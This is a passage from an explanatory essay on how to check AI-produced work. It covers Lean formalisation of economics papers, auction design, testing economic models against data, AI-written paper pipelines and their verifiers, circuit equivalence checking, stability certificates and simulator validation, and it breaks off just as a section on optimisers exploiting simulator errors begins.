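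### Formalising whole papers

Other economists are formalising research papers one at a time. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a library and a workflow for researchers who do not know Lean:

1. An AI agent reads a paper and extracts its definitions and theorems.
2. It writes them in Lean in one short file, without the proofs.
3. It proves them in other files, following the paper's own arguments where possible, and Lean checks the proofs.
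4. An AI judge compares the short file with the paper, and a dashboard lets people do the same and record what they have reviewed.
5. The agent reports any mistakes it found, any assumptions it added, and any proofs that differ from the paper's.

Formalizing one paper in Lean uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month AI subscription. By July 2026 the library had 20 complete papers and almost a million lines of Lean. Fourteen were Garg's own, which helps because an author knows what the theorems should mean. The others include Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on matching students with colleges and a 2007 study of the auctions search engines use to sell advertising.

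The project, since renamed *Applied Modeling Lib*, has grown to 38 complete papers and about 2.4 million lines, but human review has not kept up. People have reviewed none of the six statements selected from the Gale and Shapley paper, and none of those selected from Naor's 1969 paper on charging tolls to shorten queues. "Formalised" here means that Lean accepted the proofs and that AI systems compared the statements with the paper. Garg considers the translation from paper to Lean the step where errors are most common.

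*formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, marks 19 of its 804 listed results as proving less than their names suggest.

### Checking the assumptions

Lean's list of axioms is little help in finding a model's economic assumptions, because these are normally conditions in the theorem, which the list does not include. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) formalises work on how people choose between gambles. Its main theorems use only the three standard axioms, but some also depend on unproved conditions in their statements. Other assumptions are inside definitions. For example, a formal version of Vickrey's theorem would define a winner's profit as value minus price, and so assume that bidders care about nothing else.

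People and AI systems can test a list of assumptions without data, most simply by looking for a case that satisfies them all. If the assumptions contradict each other, no such case exists, and every conclusion follows from them. For example, in 1979 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that, for a broad class of group decisions, no payment rule can always do three things at once: make honesty each person's best strategy, choose the most valuable outcome, and have the payments add up to zero. An AI system could assume a rule with all three properties and prove that it doubles everyone's income, and the kernel would accept the proof.

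A concrete example, which Lean can check, rules this out. For the second-price auction, two bidders with values of $100 and $90 are enough. The example should not be trivial, since an auction with no bidders satisfies almost any assumption.

The assumptions may also contain the conclusion. If an AI system defines a rational bidder as one who bids their true value, its theorem that rational bidders are honest only restates the definition. One test is to try to derive the assumption from the conclusion. If that is as easy as the original proof, as it is with Martin's version of Aumann's theorem, the proof has added very little.

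If a proof still compiles after someone removes an assumption, the theorem does not need that assumption. *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means* (2026) describes how such a check simplified a theory of automated market makers, which are programs that exchange one digital currency for another by a formula. An early version of the theory assumed that the order of trades did not matter in a certain sense, but the Lean work showed that the main result holds without this assumption.

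If a proof fails without an assumption, a different proof might still work, so only a counterexample shows that the assumption is necessary. Vickrey's theorem needs the assumption that only one item is for sale. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz give a counterexample in their 2007 study of search advertising. Two advertising slots bring 200 and 199 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Each winner pays the next-highest bid per click. If everyone bids their true value, the first advertiser pays $4 a click for the top slot and makes 200 × $6 = $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it gets the second slot at $2 a click and makes 199 × $8 = $1,592.

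The theorem also assumes that bidders don't care about their rivals' profits. Someone who values the painting at $100 and expects a rival to bid $120 could bid $119, just to make the rival pay more. An economist can learn from the two counterexamples what to look for before applying the theorem, but not how common such bidders are.

### The most polished draft

An AI system that writes economic theory can get both the derivation and the assumptions wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) compared three ways of working with such a system, all using Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, Claude wrote a single careful proof and checked its own work. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute what Claude proposed, and simulations tested some of the claims. In the third, several agents worked like a research team, marked every gap, and needed a reviewer's approval before calling a result finished.

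The task came from a model of grade inflation by Gans and Kominers, in which a student's performance depends on ability, the course's difficulty and chance. Koren asked for a system of payments that would stop people from manipulating grades. None of the three methods produced the strict kind of system Koren requested, perhaps because no such system exists.

The single proof looked the most finished but had been checked the least. Its stated limits did include the lack of a proof that the payments balanced. The pair caught three of its own false claims, one of them about balanced payments. The team's reviewer rejected a plan to reward honest grading. The plan scored each grader with a number designed to be independent of what that grader knew, so reporting honestly earned no more than always giving the same report.

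Two of the methods produced the same unusual formula for how one person's choice affects everyone else. Koren takes this as a sign that the formula is right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods used the same AI model.

Koren concludes that outside checking matters more than the model's ability. The test cannot establish this, because it used the same main model throughout, on one problem, with one person in charge. Koren also warns that nobody has verified the mathematics in the paper. But the errors were real, and they show why a reader should ask how a result was checked before being impressed by the writing.

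### Auctions designed by AI

Nobody knows in general which auction earns the most when a seller offers several different items to several bidders. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), Dütting, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to design such auctions. Their RegretNet takes all the bids and computes who gets each item and how much each bidder pays. Training rewards revenue and penalises regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying.

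A program estimates regret by starting with a false bid and repeatedly adjusting it to increase the bidder's profit. If it finds a false bid that earns more than the honest one, anyone can confirm the flaw by running the auction with each bid. But the program may miss such a bid even when one exists.

Suppose an AI-designed auction follows the second-price rule, except that a winner who bids between $73.20 and $73.21 pays nothing. A bidder who values the item at $100 and whose best rival bids $60 makes $40 by bidding its true value and $100 by bidding $73.205. A program that tries 1,000 random bids between $0 and $200 has a 95 per cent chance of missing that one-cent gap. Gradually adjusting the bid to raise profit does no better, because every winning bid outside the gap earns the same $40.

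In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), Curry, Chiang and colleagues show how to rule out such gaps. They build the network from parts simple enough for an optimisation program to analyse exactly. The program can then prove an upper limit on how much a bidder could gain from any lie, including lies that nobody has tried. But each proof applies to only one set of true values, so any finite number of proofs leaves infinitely many sets unchecked.

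Another approach is to design the auction so that lying doesn't help. The auction offers each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bids, then picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their own bid. A lie can't change the menu, so it can't get the bidder a better option and may get a worse one. In a second-price auction, for example, the two options are getting nothing for $0 and getting the painting for the highest rival bid.

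With several items, two bidders' menus may lead them to choose the same painting. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) prevents this by adjusting the menus' prices after training. It checks a grid of possible values and uses a limit on how quickly the menus can change to cover the values in between, so the guarantee holds for all the values the auction allows.

The guarantee does not cover the seller's revenue. Developers usually train these networks on made-up values, for example by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and real bidders may value the items differently. Real bidders may also bid too much even when honest bidding is best, as most of Kagel and Levin's volunteers did.

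## How can an economic model be tested against the world?

Checking a model's derivation does not show whether people and firms behave as the model assumes. To test that, economists usually start by comparing the model with past data, which can provide strong evidence against it but only weak evidence for it.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Suppose a town had 100 bakery jobs in one year, 101 the next and 103 the year after. The annual increase might grow by one each year, which makes the next figure 106, or it might double each year, which makes the next figure 107. Both rules fit all three figures, but ten years after the starting year, the first rule gives 155 jobs and the second gives 1,123.

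The two minimum-wage models can also fit the same historical data. If past increases were small and employment hardly changed, an economist can fit the model with many competing firms by assuming that firms react slowly, and the single-employer model by assuming that the employer has only a little power over wages.

AI has made it easy to write a plausible theory for any pattern. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov present a pipeline that computes more than 30,000 figures from company accounts and tests whether each one predicts stock returns. Strict filters left 95 of them. A language model then wrote four complete papers about each, 380 in total. One explained the pattern by news that spreads slowly among investors, another by companies' production decisions, and a third by households' consumption, while the fourth could use any theory.

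The theory in each of these papers fits its finding because the language model already had the finding when it wrote the theory, so the finding gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another. But the theories differ in what else they imply. If news spreads slowly, for instance, the pattern should be stronger among companies that few analysts follow, and anyone can check this in data the pipeline did not use. Some of the 95 patterns may also be due to chance. Even if none of the 30,000 figures had any predictive value, about 1,500 would pass a single test at the usual 5 per cent level.

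The standard remedy is a held-out test, which uses data that played no part in building the model. With language models, it is hard to know which data those are. An AI system asked to forecast unemployment in 2009 from figures up to 2007 was probably trained on many accounts of the financial crisis, so it may give bank failures a prominent role in its model because of that hindsight. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, raises a similar doubt about language models that suggest ways to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. The language models proposed using the distance from a student's home to the nearest college, but this is a standard method that they may have reproduced from their training data. The safest test uses outcomes from after the AI system's training ended.

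### Completeness

Some errors are unavoidable, so a model's raw accuracy is hard to interpret. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be a striking success in predicting stock prices, but very poor in predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose measuring how much of the predictable variation a theory captures:

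completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error is the error the best possible predictor would make using the same information. If the naive error is 10, the model's error is 4 and the lowest achievable error is 3, completeness is (10 − 4)/(10 − 3) = 6/7, or 86 per cent. A better formula could reduce the error by at most one more point. To reduce it further, researchers would have to measure something new.

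Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which learns the best prediction for each exact situation. The table needs many observations of the same situation, which a laboratory can provide. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, was 95 per cent complete in predicting how much people would pay for simple gambles. The best model they tested for how people imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete.

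A national economy never repeats a situation exactly, so a lookup table can't serve as the benchmark for the wage model. Economists can use a flexible machine-learning algorithm instead, but a poor algorithm makes the economic model look more complete than it is. If the algorithm's error is 3 when 1 was achievable, the true completeness in the example is 6/9, or 67 per cent.

### Restrictiveness

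A theory can be nearly complete because it has found a real regularity or because it can fit almost anything. To tell these apart, Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang propose in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) to try the theory on invented data:

1. Generate many random patterns of behaviour.
2. Adjust the theory to fit each pattern as closely as it can.
3. Average the errors that remain, and divide by the average error of a naive model on the same patterns.

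The result is the theory's restrictiveness. A score of 0 means the theory can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the naive model does. Liang reports that prospect theory scores 0.28 for gambles with two possible outcomes, which means its errors on random patterns average 28 per cent of the naive model's. Its 95 per cent completeness on such gambles is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since it could have fitted most other behaviour nearly as well. Prospect theory rules out more when gambles have many outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

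Both measures score the version of a theory that best fits the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) instead fixes the theory's adjustable numbers in advance, at values that earlier studies support. On one set of gambles, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its fitted completeness. Expected utility, an older theory in which people weigh each outcome by its true probability, kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, in which people particularly dislike results that fall short of what they expected, kept 3 per cent, so nearly all its apparent success on these gambles had come from fitting its numbers to them.

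A new economic model produced by an AI system has no earlier studies to support it, but the system's developers can still record its specific numerical predictions before the system has access to the test data.

### Transfer to new settings

Economists usually want to use a model in a setting other than the one they fitted it to. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) call a model's error in the new setting its transfer error. They compared prospect theory with a random forest, a flexible machine-learning algorithm, on gambles that different groups of volunteers had valued. They divided each transfer error by the smallest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. A ratio of 1 means the transferred model predicted the new group's valuations as well as the best of those methods.

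When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested each model on the same group, the machine-learning methods did slightly better for most groups. When they tested the models on different groups from those used for fitting, the middle 90 per cent of ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest therefore transferred just as well as prospect theory in the best cases, but much worse in the worst cases.

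This difference almost vanished when every group had valued the same gambles, so the economic theory helped mainly when the new gambles were unlike the old ones. That is mildly encouraging for using theory to predict the effects of a minimum-wage rise larger than any before. Liang cites a similar result for cash grants to poor families, where economic models gave better policy advice in new places than machine learning did. However, the method of Andrews and colleagues, in its basic form, assumes that old and new settings are random draws from the same pool, which may not be true of a policy that no government has tried.

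### Forecasting a new railway

Forecasting is a much harder test of a model than fitting it to past data, because nobody can fit a model to an outcome that does not exist yet. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden of the University of California, Berkeley, tested a model of commuting this way. His team surveyed commuters in the San Francisco area before they could use the new kind of train that the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was about to introduce.

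The model could predict the use of a train that nobody had ridden because it describes every way of travelling by the same features, such as time and cost. It combines them into a score *V* for each option, and the share of people who choose option *i* is

*e*^(*V*ᵢ) / (the sum of *e*^*V* over all the options).

Suppose the car and the bus have equal scores, so each carries half of all commuters. A new train scores 0.5 lower than either. Since *e*^(−0.5) is about 0.61, the train's predicted share is 0.61/(1 + 1 + 0.61), or 23 per cent.

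McFadden's team predicted that 6.3 per cent of commuters would use BART, while the official forecast was 15 per cent. The actual share was 6.2 per cent. The team's total was nearly perfect, but its model was badly wrong about how many people would walk to the stations. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* explains that the model initially treated walking to a BART station as a separate option and predicted about twelve times too many walkers. The walk to a station was often less pleasant than the walk to a bus stop, and the model had no variable for that.

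Researchers can now register a forecast by depositing a time-stamped copy that they cannot change later. The forecast should include a range as well as a single number, and name the data that will decide whether it was right. AI systems complicate this because they can register forecasts in bulk. Someone who guesses whether employment will rise or fall has one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row, but among 1,000 independent guessers there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will do so. A developer who registers 1,000 models should therefore report how all of them did.

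Registering an analysis plan in advance is a weaker safeguard. The economist Jason Furman has built a system in which Claude writes whole papers from a short request and time-stamps its plan before it sees the results. His *AI-Generated Economics Papers* includes one on US government debt whose planned test failed. The test needed surprises in the Treasury's announcements about borrowing, but the Treasury signals its intentions so clearly that there was almost nothing to measure. The paper reports this in full. A time-stamped plan makes such a failure harder to hide, but Claude may already have read about the data during training. Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers.

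### Holding back part of an experiment

Researchers can also test a model on a finished policy experiment if they fit the model without using the experiment's results. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended school. The government chose at random which villages would start first, so the others showed what would have happened without the payments.

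In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They fitted the model without using data from families who were receiving the school subsidy. They then used it to predict the subsidy's effects and compared the prediction with the experiment's results.

No family in the data used to fit the model had received a subsidy, so the researchers had to infer its effect from differences in the wages that children could earn. A child who goes to school gives up that wage. Paying a family 10 pesos when the child attends school gives it the same choice as lowering the child's wage by 10 pesos and raising the family's other income by 10 pesos. A model that captures how families respond to wages and income can therefore predict how they will respond to the payment.

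The model's predictions tracked the experimental results. Todd and Wolpin then used it to compare payment schedules that Mexico had not tried. They found that the government could increase schooling more, at a similar cost, by moving money from the early grades, which nearly all children attended anyway, to the later ones. No experiment supports that conclusion directly, but the model's success in predicting the effect of the original payments gives some reason to trust it.

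The experiment's results were not secret when Todd and Wolpin did this work, so the test was valid only if they did not adjust the model until it matched. The test would be hard to repeat fairly with a language model, which was probably trained on both the results and the 2006 paper.

### Looking for cases where models disagree

A new experiment is most useful where rival models make different predictions. Suppose the competing-firms model predicts that national employment will fall by 0.5 per cent and the single-employer model predicts that it will rise by 0.1 per cent. A survey with a margin of error of one percentage point could not distinguish between these predictions, but it could if the models predicted a fall of 3 per cent and a rise of 2 per cent for nurses in towns with only one hospital. The ministry could look for such towns in the records of earlier, smaller increases.

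Machine learning can help to find cases where an economic model predicts badly. Liang describes an experiment on a simple model of how people play an unfamiliar game. The model assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks the best reply. It had predicted existing laboratory data very well. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would do badly, generated new games of that kind, and had people play them. The model did predict badly, and people's play followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better.

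In a related project, Mullainathan and Rambachan used an algorithm to search for choices that expected utility theory cannot explain. It rediscovered several famous examples and found others that nobody had documented. Volunteers given the new examples also violated the theory. An AI system that proposes an economic model could search for choices that its own model cannot explain, but volunteers would still be needed to test whether people make those choices.

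### The Lucas critique

A model can predict well for years and then fail because the government uses it to change policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that changing a policy changes how people behave, so a relationship that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

One of Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose most past changes in income were temporary, and families spent only 20 cents of each extra dollar because they expected their income to fall back. An economist who fits a model to this record will predict that a tax cut of $1,000 a year will raise each family's annual spending by $200. But if families believe the cut is permanent, they may spend nearly all of it. The economist has wrongly assumed that families respond to income they expect to keep as they did to temporary income.

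The minimum-wage model has the same weakness. Shops may have absorbed the cost of past increases if those were rare and small. But if they expect the 10 per cent rise to be the first of many, they may install self-service tills before it takes effect. More data from the earlier period would only make the estimate of the old behaviour more precise.

Lucas's remedy was to model the aims and expectations behind people's decisions, in the hope that these stay the same when policy changes. Todd and Wolpin tried to do this, as did McFadden, by estimating how people weigh money against other things. They had to assume that these preferences are stable, but a school subsidy, for example, might eventually change what parents think a girl's education is worth.

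### A policy that nobody has tried

Completeness and restrictiveness concern situations that researchers have already observed or invented, so a good score on both only indirectly supports a prediction about a new policy. Transfer tests are more relevant, especially if the ministry can find countries that made comparable increases and check whether a model fitted in one works in another.

Before a policy is tried, the strongest evidence available for a model is that it correctly predicted the effects of an earlier policy that was new at the time, as in Mexico and San Francisco. This evidence is more convincing the more closely the earlier policy resembled the proposed one. Experiments on questions where the models' predictions differ can also rule out a rival model before the ministry has to choose.

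A registered forecast of the effects of the 10 per cent rise can be checked only after the rise, which is too late to help with the decision. Even then, the forecast can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. The ministry could first raise the minimum wage in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest. This would remove much of the uncertainty, but firms can move jobs between districts, which they could not do after a national rise. Firms may also react differently if they think the trial is temporary, which is Lucas's point again.

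### A thousand AI-written papers

AI systems now also carry out empirical work. Between January and April 2026, Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 papers, each about the effects of a policy such as a tax or a law. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code chooses a question, fetches public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Eleven models from seven other providers share the reviewing, and each finished paper enters a tournament against published research.

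Checking all these papers by hand would have cost too much. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, therefore classified the kinds of error and measured how many errors different AI verifiers could find. Around the start of 2025 the best models found about 30 per cent. By February 2026 they found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent in papers with a single error. The verifiers missed more when a paper contained several errors, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to which papers a person should check.

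By September the two researchers had scanned all 1,000 papers but were still analysing the results. The Economist reported the totals on 19 November, in an article that Cowen (2026) quotes at length in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The verifier found at least one error in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the paper's headline result.

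A verifier that runs many checks on each paper is likely to raise some false alarms, even on a flawless paper. The number of severe errors is therefore more informative than the finding that every paper had at least one error. The severe errors that matter most are those a reader can confirm by running the code.

The Economist also asked Refine, whose reviewing tool several leading journals are trying, to check work by human economists. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and a person looked over the serious ones. About one paper in ten contained a grave error.

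The two exercises are not directly comparable, according to the article, so they don't show that AI-written papers are eight times as likely to be seriously flawed. They used different checkers, and an error that counted as "severe" in one might not have counted as "grave" in the other. A person could dismiss Refine's false alarms, while the Zurich count comes from an AI verifier alone. The journal papers had also passed referees and editors who reject most of what they receive, whereas only other AI systems had reviewed the Zurich papers. A fair comparison would give the same checkers a mixture of human and AI drafts on similar questions, without saying who wrote which.

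Tournaments between AI and human papers do not settle the matter either, because their results conflict. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) collected the scores of 981 AI papers from Project APE and 41 human papers, which an AI judge had compared in pairs. The human papers averaged 1,743 Elo points and the AI papers 1,263. But in a study by Serafin Grundl, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), three AI reviewers all ranked the submissions of three AI systems above those of human researchers.

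Zampa also found that the AI papers scored better on topics with a large existing literature, while the human papers did not. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 41 human papers and the AI judge may itself give familiar topics higher scores. If the pattern is real, AI-written research is weakest on unusual policies, where a ministry has the least other evidence to consult.

### Different answers from the same data

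A single AI-written estimate also doesn't show how much the result depends on choices made during the analysis. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked each of them six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6 per cent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it fell by nearly 5 per cent.

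Both answers are right, because the price of a share rose by roughly 11 per cent a year. The question's specification was incomplete because it did not define "volume". Where Gao and Xiao did define the measure, as with the gap between buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a decline and most put it at just over 6 per cent a year. The ministry's question is ambiguous in the same way. "Employment" could mean jobs or hours worked, and firms may respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting hours without dismissing anyone.

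The choice of measure also depended on the AI model. To judge how efficient the market was, 87 of the 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one measure, and all 50 running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. Someone who ran only Opus would have seen every agent choose the same measure and might have mistaken that agreement for evidence that the measure was right.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise the reports, which did not narrow the range of estimates. But after the agents were shown the five highest-rated reports, the spread of estimates among agents using the same kind of measure shrank by 80 to 99 per cent on most of the questions. The agents had copied the examples, so their agreement adds no independent support, and the range of their original answers is more informative.

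Human researchers disagree too. In an earlier project, 164 teams analysed the same financial data, and the spread between their estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty in a single estimate. *AI "Errors"* (Menkveld, 2026) describes a parallel study that gave AI systems the same instructions as those teams. According to Gao and Xiao, the study's 158 runs of GPT-5.2 used a narrow set of methods. Similar estimates from AI runs may therefore show only that the runs tend to use the same methods.

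### Rerunning published research

An AI system can also rerun other people's work. Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package containing their data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 packages from five leading journals. For 3,460 of them (78 per cent), it flagged a discrepancy in the article or its appendices.

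Refine found grave errors in only about 10 per cent of papers from the top journals. This figure and the discrepancy rate can both be right, because a discrepancy may be as small as a wrong digit in an appendix. An error rate therefore means little without a definition of what counts as an error.

The workflow also tested how much the results of 1,908 articles depend on a few observations, by removing small amounts of data and recalculating. In 963 of the articles, dropping a single unit, which might be one person or one region, changed a reported estimate by more than 100 per cent. If the estimate is that a higher minimum wage cuts employment by 0.5 per cent, a change that large would more than double the cut or turn it into an increase. For an estimate close to zero, the same percentage change may be trivial.

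Rerunning a study's original code will repeat any mistake in its design. Writing new code is a better test. The Economist describes a study in which Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI systems reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed, the AI and the researchers were at fault about equally often, and with better AI models the fault lay more often with the researchers. But new code for the same method cannot show that the method was unsuitable. If a study compares regions that raised the minimum wage with regions that were already growing faster, every correct program will reproduce the same misleading estimate.

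## How far can calculation and simulation verify a design?

Engineers can write down exactly what some designs have to get right, which nobody can do for a model of employment. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has one correct output for each pair of inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs, far too many to test, but a computer can sometimes prove that the circuit is right for all of them.

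### Comparing two circuits

Suppose an AI system proposes a new circuit for the carry, the digit that passes to the next column in an addition. In binary arithmetic, the carry is 1 when at least two of the three input bits *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. A trusted circuit computes it as

(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (*b* and *c*),

while the new one, which needs fewer gates if the adder already computes "*a* differs from *b*", uses

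(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and "*a* differs from *b*").

Engineers can compare the two by equivalence checking. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) sets out the usual method:

1. Feed the same inputs to both circuits.
2. Add gates that compare the outputs and give 1 if any of them differ. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter.
3. Translate the miter into a list of true-or-false conditions, including the condition that its final output is 1.
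4. Ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for a setting of the variables that meets every condition, to find one.

If the solver finds a setting, the circuits differ on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running both. If the AI system had proposed "*a* or (*b* and *c*)", the solver could have returned *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0, where the carry should be 0 but the circuit gives 1. The actual proposal has no such input, because both circuits output the shared value of *a* and *b* when those are equal and output *c* otherwise.

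A solver that reports no difference might have a bug, so it should also supply a proof. One kind of proof step takes two conditions, such as "*p* or *q*" and "not *p* or *r*", and concludes "*q* or *r*". The proof ends when the steps reach a contradiction, which shows that no input can make the outputs differ. A separate program can check this proof, called a certificate, step by step. The specialised solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) record such proofs for equivalence problems and return "unknown" when they can't settle one.

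Some comparisons are very hard for solvers, including those between circuits that should agree because of a rule such as *xy* = *yx*. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) proves lower bounds on the size of the formulas needed to link the parts of such a problem when it is split in certain natural ways. If the solver runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the circuits agree.

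Equivalence checking also depends on the trusted circuit being right, and it covers only logic. The new circuit could compute every carry correctly and still be too slow for the chip's clock.

### Stability certificates

A controller's requirements concern how a system moves over time. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for the heat exchanger's pump. Let *x* be how far the chip is above its target temperature and *y* how far the pump is below its normal speed, in suitable units. Suppose they change at the rates

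*x*′ = −*x* + *y* and *y*′ = −*x* − *y*.

When the pump runs slowly, the chip warms up, which makes the controller speed up the pump. The manufacturer wants to know whether the system always returns to rest, at *x* = *y* = 0.

A simulation can follow only one starting point at a time. A Lyapunov function covers all of them at once. It is a quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and falling whenever the system is not at rest. Here the squared distance from rest, *V* = *x*² + *y*², will do. Its rate of change is

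2*xx*′ + 2*yy*′ = 2*x*(−*x* + *y*) + 2*y*(−*x* − *y*) = −2(*x*² + *y*²) = −2*V*.

So *V* shrinks towards zero from every starting point, and the distance from rest falls by about 63 per cent in each unit of time. The temperature alone would not show this, because a chip that starts on target with a slow pump warms up at first, even though *V* is falling.

No general method finds a Lyapunov function for every stable system, and squared distance often fails. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, give the example

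*x*′ = −7*x* − *y*²*e*^(*x*+*y*) and *y*′ = −6*x*²*y*³ + 5*ye*^*y* sin *x*.

At *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 1, the squared distance from rest is growing at a rate of about 1.9. Their AI system proposed

*V* = 90*x*² + *y*²(75*e*^(2*x*) + 36*e*^*x* + 20),

which is falling at that point, at a rate of about 500. It would be hard to guess this formula, but an engineer can test it without knowing where it came from.

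SLyM uses a small language model to choose the terms of the formula and a standard optimisation method to set their coefficients. It found acceptable functions for 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, while the best other tool found them for 68. An acceptable function has not necessarily been proved valid, because the tests combined formal checks with numerical sampling, which can miss a small region where *V* rises.

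*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a certificate only if a solver or Lean has proved every condition. The system also produces barrier certificates, which show that a device never enters a dangerous state. In one example, the device starts within 0.6 units of its rest point and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The AI system proposed a control rule and used the circle of radius 1 around the rest point as the barrier. If the device moves inwards at every point of that circle, it can never leave the circle and reach the disc.

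Solvers proved the simpler conditions, but the solver ran out of time after 30 seconds on the condition about moving inwards, which contains a cosine. An AI agent then proved that condition in Lean on the third attempt. The proof shows that 1 − *x*² − *y*², which is zero on the circle and positive inside it, increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

The system found and proved certificates for 81 of 105 problems. It managed 57 with solvers but not Lean, and 60 with Lean alone. It also solved 8 of 10 problems that BarrierBench, a 2025 test of language models on safety certificates, had reported as unsolved.

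Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier methods, which together had solved 19 of the 51 problems they could handle. Under the exact conditions, 11 of the 19 certificates passed, four failed, and the solver's result was inconclusive for the other four. All four certificates from a 2025 method based on neural networks passed. The exact conditions are stricter than those used by some tools, which leave out a small region around the rest point where numerical checks are difficult. A system could circle in that region forever without settling.

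A proved certificate still covers only the equations. If the real pump responds half a second late, the manufacturer has to add the delay to the equations and prove a new certificate.

### Checking the simulator

The heat exchanger's branching channels are too irregular for a formula, so engineers simulate them. A simulator divides the metal and coolant into small cells, often divides time into short steps, and approximates how heat and coolant move between cells. Its answer can be wrong because the approximation is poor, the code has a bug, or the equations do not describe the device.

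A weight on a frictionless spring shows how the approximation can go wrong. Its energy never changes. The simplest way to simulate it, Euler's method, treats the speed and force as constant during each time step. In suitable units, a step of length *h* then multiplies the energy by 1 + *h*², so the simulated weight gains energy from nowhere. After 10 units of time, the results are:

| Step length | Number of steps | Energy, compared with the start |
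| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 270% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 111% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 101% |

An engineer could notice this error by seeing that the answer keeps changing as the steps get shorter, that energy is not conserved, or that the result disagrees with the known exact solution.

The same checks work for the heat exchanger. Suppose the simulator predicts a chip temperature of 77 degrees with cells 1 millimetre wide, 80 degrees with half-millimetre cells, and 80.75 with quarter-millimetre cells. The prediction rises by 3 degrees and then by 0.75, a quarter as much. If each further halving also cuts the rise to a quarter, the prediction will settle at 81 degrees, which is above the 80-degree limit. The design seemed to meet the limit only because the first grid was too coarse.

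Conservation of energy provides another test. If the chip produces 500 watts and 10 grams of water flow through the exchanger each second, the water should leave about 12 degrees warmer than it entered. If the simulated water is only 8 degrees warmer, it is carrying away about 335 watts. Unless the exchanger loses the other 165 watts to the air, the simulation does not conserve energy.

Engineers can also test the simulator on a straight round pipe, where the exact pattern of slow, steady flow is known. For the full design, they can compare its results with those of a second simulator. This comparison is most useful if a different team wrote the second simulator and it divides up the problem differently. As with proof checkers, two programs that share code are likely to share bugs.

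All these checks can pass even if the equations are wrong, for example if the equations treat a rough channel wall as smooth. Comparing simulations with measurements can reveal such mistakes, and a simulator that has accurately predicted the performance of many real heat exchangers deserves some trust. But most of those exchangers probably had ordinary shapes, and an unusual design may depend on an effect that hardly mattered in them.

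### Designs that exploit errors

An optimiser, a program that searches for the design with the best score, can reach that score through an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers who use programs that imitate natural selection.

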